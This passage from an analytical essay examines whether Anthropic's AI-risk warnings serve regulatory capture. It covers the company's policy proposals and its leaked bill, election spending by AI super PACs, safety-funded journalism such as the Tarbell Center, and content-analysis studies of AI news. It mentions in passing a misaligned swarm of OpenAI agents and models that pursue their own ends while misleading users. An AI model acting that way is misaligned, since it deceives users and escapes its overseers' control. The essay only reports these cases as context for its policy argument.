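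This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the worry. It doesn't quite show that outsiders are "just as" concerned, because Alexander gives no matching figures for company staff. Karpf also points out that the AI safety community is very small. People with different employers may still share friends, websites and assumptions, so their opinions may not be fully independent. But that objection is about groupthink rather than profit.

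Alexander's second reason is that company leaders held these fears before they had companies. In October 2013, when he had no job in technology, Amodei debated how to deal with superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared a race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories. Sam Altman wrote in a blog post in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

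Amodei is very unlikely to have faked a fear in 2013 to protect a company he would start eight years later, so Alexander has the better argument about sincerity. But Amodei's old fears don't show whether his current proposals are fair to competitors, and those proposals have changed. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. A cynic will notice that he began to support a slowdown once Anthropic was, as Karpf put it, winning the race. Amodei says he did so because AI had begun to speed up its own development in the summer of 2026 and OpenAI's agents had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. Both things happened, so the timing fits his account at least as well as the cynic's.

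The third reason to doubt the charge is that spreading fear would be a very poor strategy for gaining influence, because frightening lawmakers is a risky way to get favourable laws. This argument has some merit. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that Amodei went to Washington in December 2025 to repair his relations with the White House. Ten months later, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI's leaders were becoming "a monumental political liability".

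Still, people do try foolish schemes, and the one alleged here hasn't obviously hurt Anthropic's business. Amodei said in a 2025 statement that the company's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. By September 2026, Karpf noted, the company had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. Political trouble does real harm, but a company growing that fast can withstand a good deal of it.

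Sacks and Karpf both think actions would be better evidence of sincerity than words. In September 2026 Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they didn't want superintelligence, the easiest course was to agree not to build it. Karpf asked why a frightened man would take his company public. Amodei replies that if careful companies stop, careless companies and authoritarian governments will carry on. Someone who sincerely believed this would keep building, but so would someone who only wanted money, so Anthropic's decision to keep building is weak evidence of its leaders' motives.

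### What Anthropic has asked for

The proposals themselves are more informative. Anthropic has supported or published several since 2025, and they would burden different companies.

| | Main demands | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (2025) | Publish safety procedures | Developers with revenue of $500 million or more |
| Amodei's June 2026 essay | Outside testing; government power to block a model's release | Developers of models above a computing threshold |
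| Amodei's September 2026 essay | Evaluators inside laboratories; a coordinated slowdown | Frontier companies, all slowing together |
| Draft bill (October 2026) | Government may block a model if it can convince a court | Developers above a low computing threshold |
| Amodei's November 2026 essay | Risk assessments, audits and evaluators; limits on AI that builds AI | Mostly frontier companies, depending on the threshold |

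SB 53 supports Sacks's original charge least, because it exempts small companies and so can't overwhelm them with paperwork. Anthropic helped write the exemption. The law could still benefit Anthropic in another way, because Anthropic already publishes its safety procedures and loses little when its large rivals have to do the same.

Karpf makes this complaint about the September plan, which he calls "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". He is particularly scathing about the evaluators. He argues that bank supervisors have power because the government sends them, whereas an evaluator invited in by a company is more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He also predicts that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the engineers alongside them earn will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. METR's critical October review, which Anthropic did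 not block, is some evidence against this prediction, though one review doesn't prove that the arrangement will last.

Karpf wants stricter government enforcement instead. Timothy Noah (2026) took a similar position in The New Republic. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, he thought Trump foolish to deny that AI needed regulation, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Sacks makes much the same accusation but concludes that there should be fewer rules. Worry about regulatory capture can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns who writes the rules, not whether the danger calls for any.

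The slowdown in Amodei's September plan might violate antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to restrict what they produce, so Amodei wanted the government's help. He wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down but should stop asking for a legal waiver "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He preferred to rely on product liability to discipline them.

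Sacks has a point that a cartel would want an agreement under which every leading company slows down and none loses its position. But frightened competitors would want the same agreement, because a company that slows down alone falls behind. To tell the two apart, it would help to know whether outsiders decide when the slowdown ends and whether new companies can enter the market while it lasts. In the worst cases, product liability is a poor substitute for such an agreement, because it makes companies pay after the harm, and a company can't cover the damage from a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

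### The leaked bill

The critics' best evidence is a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to change it.

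Amodei's public essay of four months earlier had asked for considerably more than the private draft. In it, he wanted the government to be able to block a model if outside testing revealed an unacceptable risk in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. An imminent catastrophe is much harder to prove than an unacceptable risk, and an official who has to wait until a catastrophe is imminent may act too late.

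The draft could have an innocent explanation. A court hearing would provide the protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions that the June essay also called for, and Anthropic may have been drafting what it thought Congress would pass. But a company that wants strong rules doesn't usually open negotiations by asking for weak ones, and the draft is what one would expect if Anthropic's lobbyists were less worried than its chief executive.

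The draft is odd evidence of fear-mongering, though. Someone who spreads fear to get harsh rules should ask for harsh rules, but safety advocates complained that these rules were soft and that Anthropic had asked for less than its own warnings seemed to justify.

Sacks complained that the bill reached too many companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quoted a post in which he allowed that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". But the bill counted any model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Leading models now take about 10²⁷, 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. As computing gets cheaper, more startups will cross the bill's threshold.

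The two complaints are compatible, and together they are worse for Anthropic than either is alone. A law that reaches many small companies but rarely stops a large one is close to what a company would draft if it wanted to profit from regulation. The low threshold does have a safety rationale, since better training methods let smaller models do what only the largest could do before. That would justify testing small models for specific dangers, but not requiring the same paperwork from a startup as from Anthropic.

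### Sacks's verdict on the November plan

On 30 November, Amodei published a stronger plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside laboratories, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to an Axios column summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

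VandeHei and Allen's column, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), took the opposite view, that the companies didn't trust themselves to control what they were making. Political Wire quoted it in *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026), then asked whether the companies just wanted to block new competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for limits on the same day. Rules that bind all three could give them an edge over everyone else, so the suspicion is reasonable, but Political Wire offered no evidence for it.

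The accusation fits some parts of the plan better than others. The waiting period would apply only to the few companies whose models are good enough to help build their successors, so it would not affect a startup that makes software for dentists. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh reported in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic had already begun to follow a 14-day version of the rule. He also described the plan as a federal floor, not a ceiling, which would leave states free to pass stricter laws. A company trying to escape strict laws would want a ceiling, and the October draft had leaned toward one. Anthropic may have changed its position in response to critics, or because Democrats had just won both houses of Congress.

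*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. If the proposals were a plot to capture Congress, they had had very little success so far.

Sacks's case is strongest on the threshold. On the day the plan appeared, he repeated that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would impose costs that rich laboratories could absorb and small developers could not. He is right that such costs are harder on small developers, and Anthropic has shown that it knows how to prevent them, because SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. If Anthropic put the same exemption into its federal proposals, it would give up most of the advantage over startups that Sacks accuses it of seeking. If it refused, it would owe startups an explanation, and citing the danger of extinction would not be enough.

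## Who pays for the arguments and for the reporting

Anthropic's critics judge its warnings by what the company stands to gain. The same test should apply to everyone else who funds a side in this argument, including investors who want fewer rules and philanthropists who want more safety work. Money affects how often people hear a claim and who gets hired to check it.

### Election spending

In August 2025 a super PAC called Leading the Future launched with $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, senior figures at OpenAI and other backers. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that Leading the Future planned to defeat candidates who favoured stricter AI regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026)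 reported that it also wanted to block state AI laws. A rival network, Public First, started a few months later and supports tighter rules.

Much of the rival network's money comes from the AI company Anthropic, which gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026 and promised another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei personally gave the super PAC $1 million. Bloomberg put the total from Amodei and five employees at more than $2.2 million, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026).

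Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's money on elections, but that money can still free up other donors' money for campaigns. If a group needs $10 million for lobbying and Anthropic covers it, the group can spend $10 million from other donors on campaigns.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million (42 percent) supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature. Bores lost in June and later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

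Leading the Future grew cautious after the primaries. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how much voters disliked AI. Another possible reason is that backing a sure winner earns goodwill from a future member of Congress at little risk.

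The industry's advertising had already softened by November 2025. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* described 30-second advertisements from Leading the Future's nonprofit arm that a viewer could easily have taken for safety advertisements. In them, the group called on lawmakers to set some AI standards that would protect children, jobs and intellectual property and let American companies win.

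Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treated OpenAI, Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz's founders as one industry trying to buy the rules it wants. It counted more than $180 million that these and other AI donors gave before the midterms to industry-affiliated super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. The center campaigns for limits on political spending, so it has a reason to make the total sound alarming, but it is right to include Anthropic. Anthropic's $40 million is less than a quarter of the total, which makes it hard to argue that safety advocates have bought the political debate.

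Both networks should also have to disclose where their money comes from and where it goes. Bot Mutiny, citing Sledge's article, reported that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. Anthropic announced its July gift itself.

Some political donations by Anthropic's leaders have no obvious connection with safety, and executives in any industry might make similar ones. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) traced $250,000 from Brown to a Republican super PAC and noted that his turn to Republican causes coincided with the company's efforts to win over the Trump administration.

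### Fellows in government

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In an October 2023 Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon warned that the network could crowd out other worries about AI and benefit the leading companies with ties to it.

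Some of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that had received $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, another of the couple's organizations, gave the institute $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

Congressional offices have small budgets and few people who understand AI. The programme's defenders can point to this need, but it is also why a donor who supplies such people gains influence. Safety advocates would rightly object if Andreessen Horowitz paid the salaries of a dozen congressional advisers on AI. Some safety donors also have a financial interest in AI. Jaan Tallinn, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

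### The Tarbell Center and NBC News

Safety donors also pay for journalism, mostly through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Cillian Crosson founded in 2022. Its fellows take a three-month course and then spend nine months in a newsroom, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Hosts have included CBS News, MIT Technology Review and Time. Tarbell pays each fellow up to $70,000, so the newsroom gets an extra reporter at little or no cost.

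On 15 October 2025, NBC News published *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), a story by its Tarbell fellow. It reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas as part of the company's legal battle with Elon Musk, and that they considered this intimidation. Krietzberg's *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had played the subpoenas down as routine fact-finding.

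OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the article's author. One of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, was also one of the groups in the story. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published by Semafor, made the complaint public in December.

Crosson told Tani that Tarbell kept "a strict firewall between our funding and our fellows' editorial output" and never directed coverage, assignments or angles. He found it telling that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. People at NBC, Bloomberg and the Verge's parent company confirmed that their own editors supervised the fellows.

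Tani credited the fellows with legitimate scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But he advised editors to "think twice before welcoming journalists paid by an outside organization" with an ideological position, at a time when trust in the media was at a record low. Semafor had taken on a Tarbell fellow earlier that year but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

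OpenAI was right that NBC should have disclosed the funding from the start. Readers should know if a group that accuses a company in a story also helps pay the reporter. But OpenAI's complaint doesn't cast doubt on the subpoenas, which Kwon had defended in public, and Tani wrote that the company was frustrated by the funding rather than the reporting.

The disclosure also concerned one of Tarbell's smaller donors. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of safety grants, lists about $26 million in gifts to Tarbell since 2022. The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, about 0.6 percent of the total. Tallinn gave $2.1 million, including $807,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in September 2026. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million, or 89 percent, so concerns about Tarbell's independence apply mainly to that funding.

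### What AI companies pay newsrooms for

OpenAI funds journalism too. Its first large grant, to the American Journalism Project in 2023, was half cash and half credits for its own software, according to CJR's *AI, the media, and the lessons of the past* (2023). The following year, OpenAI and Microsoft put $10 million into a programme run by the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news. Nieman Lab reported that half of this was also in credits. In July 2026 OpenAI renewed its partnership with the American Journalism Project, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). In September it promised Lenfest another $10 million, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026). Microsoft had not decided whether to renew its support.

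The table compares these grants with two programmes that pay for reporting about AI.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project (2023) | $5 million cash, $5 million credits | AI experiments in local newsrooms |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Lenfest Institute (2024) | $5 million cash, $5 million credits | AI engineers in city newsrooms |
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project (2026) | $5 million or more | Shared AI tools for nonprofit newsrooms |
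| OpenAI | Lenfest Institute (2026) | $5 million cash, $5 million credits | More AI engineers |
| Tarbell Center | NPR and the podcast *Machine Gods* (2026) | $730,000, from a planned $10 million | Coverage of AI |
| Pulitzer Center | Nine journalists (2026–27) | Up to $25,000 each | Investigations of AI's current effects |

OpenAI's share of the first four grants is about $30 million, slightly more than Tarbell has received from all its donors. But OpenAI's money goes to engineers and software, while Tarbell pays for people who write about OpenAI. An engineer who builds a chatbot to search the Philadelphia Inquirer's archive has no say in what the paper prints about AI companies.

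But OpenAI's grants can create dependence. A newsroom that builds its tools with free credits may have to pay for those tools when the credits run out. The Inquirer's technology chief told Nieman Lab that he would much rather experiment with credits than "on my own dime". CJR compared OpenAI's first grant with the money Facebook and Google had given to news, more than $250 million each over three years. Its writer thought they had given the money partly to forestall regulation. Facebook's parent company later wound down most of its funding. When Axios asked the head of the American Journalism Project whether AI companies might do the same, she agreed that it was "totally a possibility".

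If NBC should have disclosed Tarbell's donors, the Inquirer should mention OpenAI's money whenever it covers OpenAI. Outlets should also disclose their owners' interests. According to Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026), the Washington Post has published editorials and guest columns in favour of building data centres, often without making clear that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is the largest shareholder in Amazon, which operates many of them.

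### What a firewall doesn't protect

A firewall can stop a donor from changing a story, but not from influencing which subjects get reporters, because that is what the donor is paying for. Suppose a technology desk has ten reporters, one of whom covers the safety practices of AI companies, and a donor pays for two more to cover the same subject. Nobody outside the newsroom sees a draft, but three of the desk's twelve reporters now cover that subject, raising its share of the desk from 10 to 25 percent.

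The Tarbell Center has been open about wanting an effect like this. In a 2025 appeal, it told donors that without intervention newsrooms would probably not cover AI "with the urgency required", partly because many journalists doubted that AI could endanger society. It hoped to support 10,000 stories by 2030 and wanted AI to be treated at least as urgently as climate change.

None of this shows that the resulting coverage is biased. Tarbell is filling a gap if newsrooms were neglecting AI risk, and making things worse if they were already giving it too much space. Which is true depends on how much attention AI risk deserves, and that is part of what the camps disagree about.

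The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* tried to show bias by reviewing articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows. Safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics, and many of the angles were popular with safety advocates. But most of the examples it gave, such as deepfakes, cheating, bigoted outputs and the energy use of data centres, are favourite subjects of critics who focus on AI's present harms. Only one, about models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, was close to loss of control. The review also didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, so it can't show that Tarbell's money changed the coverage.

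The Examiner's point about layoffs is better. NBC News announced large cuts in October 2025, a month after taking on its Tarbell fellow. When editors are cutting staff and an outsider offers them a free reporter for one subject, that subject has an advantage over the others.

Tarbell's influence is about to grow. In October 2026 it announced that it would give newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that it had committed about $400,000 in grants over the previous four years. Crosson now describes two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Tarbell names anyone who gives it more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support.

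Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that the new fund's priorities include accountability reporting on AI companies and investigations of lobbying and campaign finance. Coefficient Giving's own influence in Washington would be a suitable subject. If a newsroom took Tarbell's money, investigated Coefficient Giving and got its grant renewed, that would be much better evidence of independence than any statement from Crosson.

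Tarbell also publishes its own newsletter, Transformer, funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, the staff believe there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing AI that would radically reshape it, and they cover AI "through that lens". They also promise to disclose the relationship when they report on their funders. Readers can take Transformer's stated viewpoint into account, which is harder to do with a Tarbell fellow's article in a general newspaper.

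Present-harm critics have a funder with a viewpoint too. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism, accused large technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" in the announcement of its latest AI fellows, *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*. Someone who thinks Tarbell's donors compromise its fellows should also ask whether that statement might discourage a Pulitzer fellow from reporting that an extinction warning was well founded.

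### Who attacked safety advocates in September 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, many people on Twitter began to argue that tracing the funding behind AI safety would discredit the case for it. Some targeted the evaluator METR. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objected that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders and that METR worked with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the US government. Neither fact bears on whether METR is right about Anthropic's models.

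In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) asked who funds the critics of AI safety advocates. Tyler Johnston has a stake in the dispute, since he founded The Midas Project, a nonprofit that has criticized OpenAI, and was among the people OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. He concedes that well-funded groups are also working hard to spread warnings about AI.

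Johnston used AI tools to search Twitter for keywords. He collected over 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another tied AI safety to the "woke left", a third criticized METR, and a fourth held that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All of these arguments were older than the resignation, and each spiked immediately after it.

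Johnston found that much of the activity came from overlapping accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives. They included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the advocacy groups Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, and the *All-In* podcast. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". But some of the busiest critics, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", had no known industry ties. A few, such as Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

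This is good evidence that people with a financial interest in light regulation helped spread the attacks, but weak evidence that anybody coordinated them. Johnston chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his sample can't show what proportion of all critics had industry ties. Suppose 1,000 accounts criticized safety advocates that month and 50 of them had industry ties. A search for the most active accounts might find 30 of those 50 and only 20 of the other 950. In that sample, 60 percent of the accounts would have industry ties, compared with 5 percent of all the critics.

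The timing doesn't prove coordination either. Coxon's posts had 173 million views, and Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown appeared a few days later. Thousands of people would have reacted to both independently in the same week. Safety advocates also posted more that week, and a critic could produce a similar graph by searching their posts for keywords.

Critics make the same charge against the safety side. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accused effective altruists of secretly building Humans First, which presents itself as a bipartisan movement, to win over conservatives. Funding from safety donors would be worth disclosing, but it would not show that the group's conservative supporters were insincere, just as Andreessen Horowitz's money doesn't show that everyone who mocks "doomers" is paid to.

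Payments, instructions or shared scripts would be better evidence of coordination. Johnston (2026) came closer to such evidence in January in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, where he pointed to suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips from China. People who react independently to the same news seldom choose the same words. But the influencers may have copied one another or worked from the same talking points without being paid, and only records of who paid whom could rule that out.

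## What studies of news coverage have measured

The Washington Examiner looked for bias in the work of Tarbell's fellows by reading their articles and noting the subjects. Content analysis is a stricter version of this method. Researchers decide in advance how to sort articles, apply the same rules to hundreds or thousands of them, and count the results. *The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) reviewed 55 peer-reviewed papers on AI news published since 2020.

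Overall, this research doesn't support the complaint that the press is alarmist about AI. A small share of AI stories mention extinction, and many of the rest are about products, business and present uses. But most of the samples end in 2024 or earlier, so they offer little evidence of how the press covered the warnings of September 2026.

### How a content analysis works

Researchers first draw a sample, usually by searching a news archive for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and discarding articles that aren't really about it. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) found 48,201 articles from 12 news organizations and kept only 8,924, discarding false matches such as articles about Air India.

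For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) had links to 178,172 articles but could download only 31,252, because the rest were missing or behind paywalls and sign-up pages. Their results therefore describe free news better than subscription newspapers.

The team then writes a codebook, a list of questions to answer about each article. Examples might include whether the article focuses more on AI's benefits or its harms, and whom it quotes. Two or more coders separately answer the questions for the same subset of articles to check that the instructions are clear.

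Counting how often the coders agree can be misleading. Suppose two coders each read 100 headlines and each call 10 of them alarmist, but only 5 of those are the same. They have given the same answer 90 times, which sounds impressive. But if each had picked 10 headlines at random, they would still have agreed about 82 times. The usual measure, Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

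Perfect agreement gives 1 and random guessing gives about 0. Researchers generally want at least 0.80, so these two coders need better instructions.

A high alpha shows that coders applied the rules consistently, but not that the rules were good ones. Consider this invented headline:

> AI could replace half of office workers within five years, start-up founder says

A headline might report an industry claim that AI will cause mass unemployment, with nobody disputing it. Coders who classify headlines as positive, neutral or negative would mark it negative, because mass unemployment is bad news. Coders who record who makes the main claim and whether anyone disputes it would mark it as an unchallenged claim from industry. Given a thousand headlines like this, the first team would report that coverage was overwhelmingly negative, and the second that newspapers were repeating companies' sales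 pitches, even if the coders within each team agreed perfectly (an alpha of 1).

Neither codebook detects alarmism, which would require coders to compare the founder's claim with the evidence for it. None of the studies below includes that comparison, so they can show how often the news warns of something but not whether the warning was justified.

### What automated coding adds and loses

Computers can code tens of thousands of articles, far more than the few hundred that people can code with care. The simplest automated method searches for words from a list, and it makes crude mistakes. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) describes an article that contained both "threat" and "artificial intelligence". The threats were government actions against universities, and AI came up only because MIT had mentioned its "beneficial use".

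Language models are better at using context, and several recent studies rely on them. Researchers check a model's answers against those of human coders on a sample of the material. The usual score, F1, combines precision, the share of the model's picks that belong in a category, with recall, the share of true cases that the model picked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.90 out of a possible 1 when Allaham and colleagues had it sort harms into seven broad categories. It averaged only 0.60 in their larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which used a more detailed scheme. Two human coders had reached an agreement score (alpha) of 0.97 with that scheme, so the categories were clear enough for people to apply. The team kept only the six categories in which GPT-4o had found at least 70 percent of the true cases.

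A model with a mediocre score can still produce a roughly correct total. Suppose 1,000 articles belong in a category, the model finds 700 of them, and 65 percent of its picks are right. It will pick 700 / 0.65, or about 1,077 articles, which is close to the true number because the 377 wrong picks roughly offset the 300 articles it missed. The errors won't always cancel this closely, but a study like this is more reliable about how common a theme is than about which articles contain it.

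### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles by answering 40 questions about each one, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was generally above 0.80. Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent.

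| Articles | Number | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| New York Times | 60 | 43% | 38% |
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 27% | 58% |
| Quoting only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Quoting those people and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
| Quoting nobody with a stake in it | 41 | 71% | 12% |

The overall lean towards benefits comes mostly from the Journal, which supplied almost half the sample. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead by only 42 percent to 40.

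Tone varied even more with the choice of sources than with the choice of newspaper. People with a stake included company staff and university researchers describing their own systems. But the table doesn't show that the sources caused the tone, since a reporter covering a product launch will naturally interview the people who made the product, while one investigating a wrongful arrest will look for other sources. Some reporters also supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38 percent of those in the New York Times still stressed the costs, compared with 7 percent in the Journal.

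The complaint in these articles was usually that AI didn't work well enough. Over half of the 208 mentioned its shortcomings, while only five mentioned massive job losses and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Disappointment was more common than hype. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used it tended to criticize the idea as unrealistic.

This sober coverage may not have prepared readers well for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five months after the sample ended. Vicsek and colleagues point out that stories about AI's present limits can imply that the future will be much the same. They think stories of catastrophe have become more common since ChatGPT's release, but their data end too early to test this.

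### How often the news mentions existential risk

The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues covers January 2022 to October 2024, the period when ChatGPT arrived. They downloaded 42,853 English-language articles that mentioned AI. Using GPT-4o, they classified 16,312 of these as reporting at least one negative effect of AI and sorted the effects by type. About half of the 16,312 articles covered societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, a third covered legal problems such as privacy violations and discrimination, and existential risk appeared in 7.24 percent.

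That percentage is a share of stories about harm. As a share of all the AI stories, it is much smaller:

0.0724 × 16,312 ≈ 1,181 articles, and 1,181 / 42,853 ≈ 2.8 percent

Existential risk came up in about one AI story in 36. Even this may overstate the amount of alarm, because the category included wars caused by a loss of control over AI as well as extinction. An article that mentioned an extinction warning to dispute it could also count.

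But 1,181 articles in 34 months still averages more than one a day, in a sample that left out most paywalled news. Anyone who collects frightening headlines about AI can therefore find a new one almost every day, even if 35 out of 36 AI stories are about something else.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets wrote about existential risk in 9.1 percent of their stories about harm, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets. Right-leaning outlets wrote about environmental risk in 0.7 percent of these stories, compared with 2.4 percent for left-leaning outlets. The sample ends before Donald Trump's second term, so it can't show whether right-leaning outlets changed their coverage when the White House began to attack safety advocates.

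The six-country study looked more closely at the United States, using 7,893 articles about AI's harms from 69 news sites. Media Bias/Fact Check supplied the sites' political ratings. The table groups the sites by rating and shows the percentage of each group's articles that covered each of four types of harm.

| Type of harm | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7 | 25.7 |
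| Malicious use | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9 | 36.1 |
| Misinformation | 21.6 | 20.8 |

The articles show that the two sides were often worried about opposite things, so these numbers alone don't show that the American right worries more about discrimination than the left does. Right-leaning sites complained that Google's Gemini had depicted the founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT's answers might be skewed against conservatives. Left-leaning sites reported that mortgage algorithms had turned down applicants of colour. Similarly, "malicious use" included both a government plot to "make AI woke" and the use of AI to spread far-right conspiracy theories.

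The category for unsafe or unreliable systems had the same problem. It included left-leaning sites' coverage of chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break and right-leaning sites' coverage of AI wiping out humanity. Allaham and colleagues noticed these differences by reading examples, because the categories alone would not have shown them.

The results also don't change steadily from left to right. Sites rated right of centre covered socioeconomic and environmental harm more than any other group, in 40.2 percent of their articles. They differed more from sites further right than the left-leaning sites did. The right-leaning group contributed only about 460 articles, so a few busy websites could have shaped its results.

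### Differences between countries

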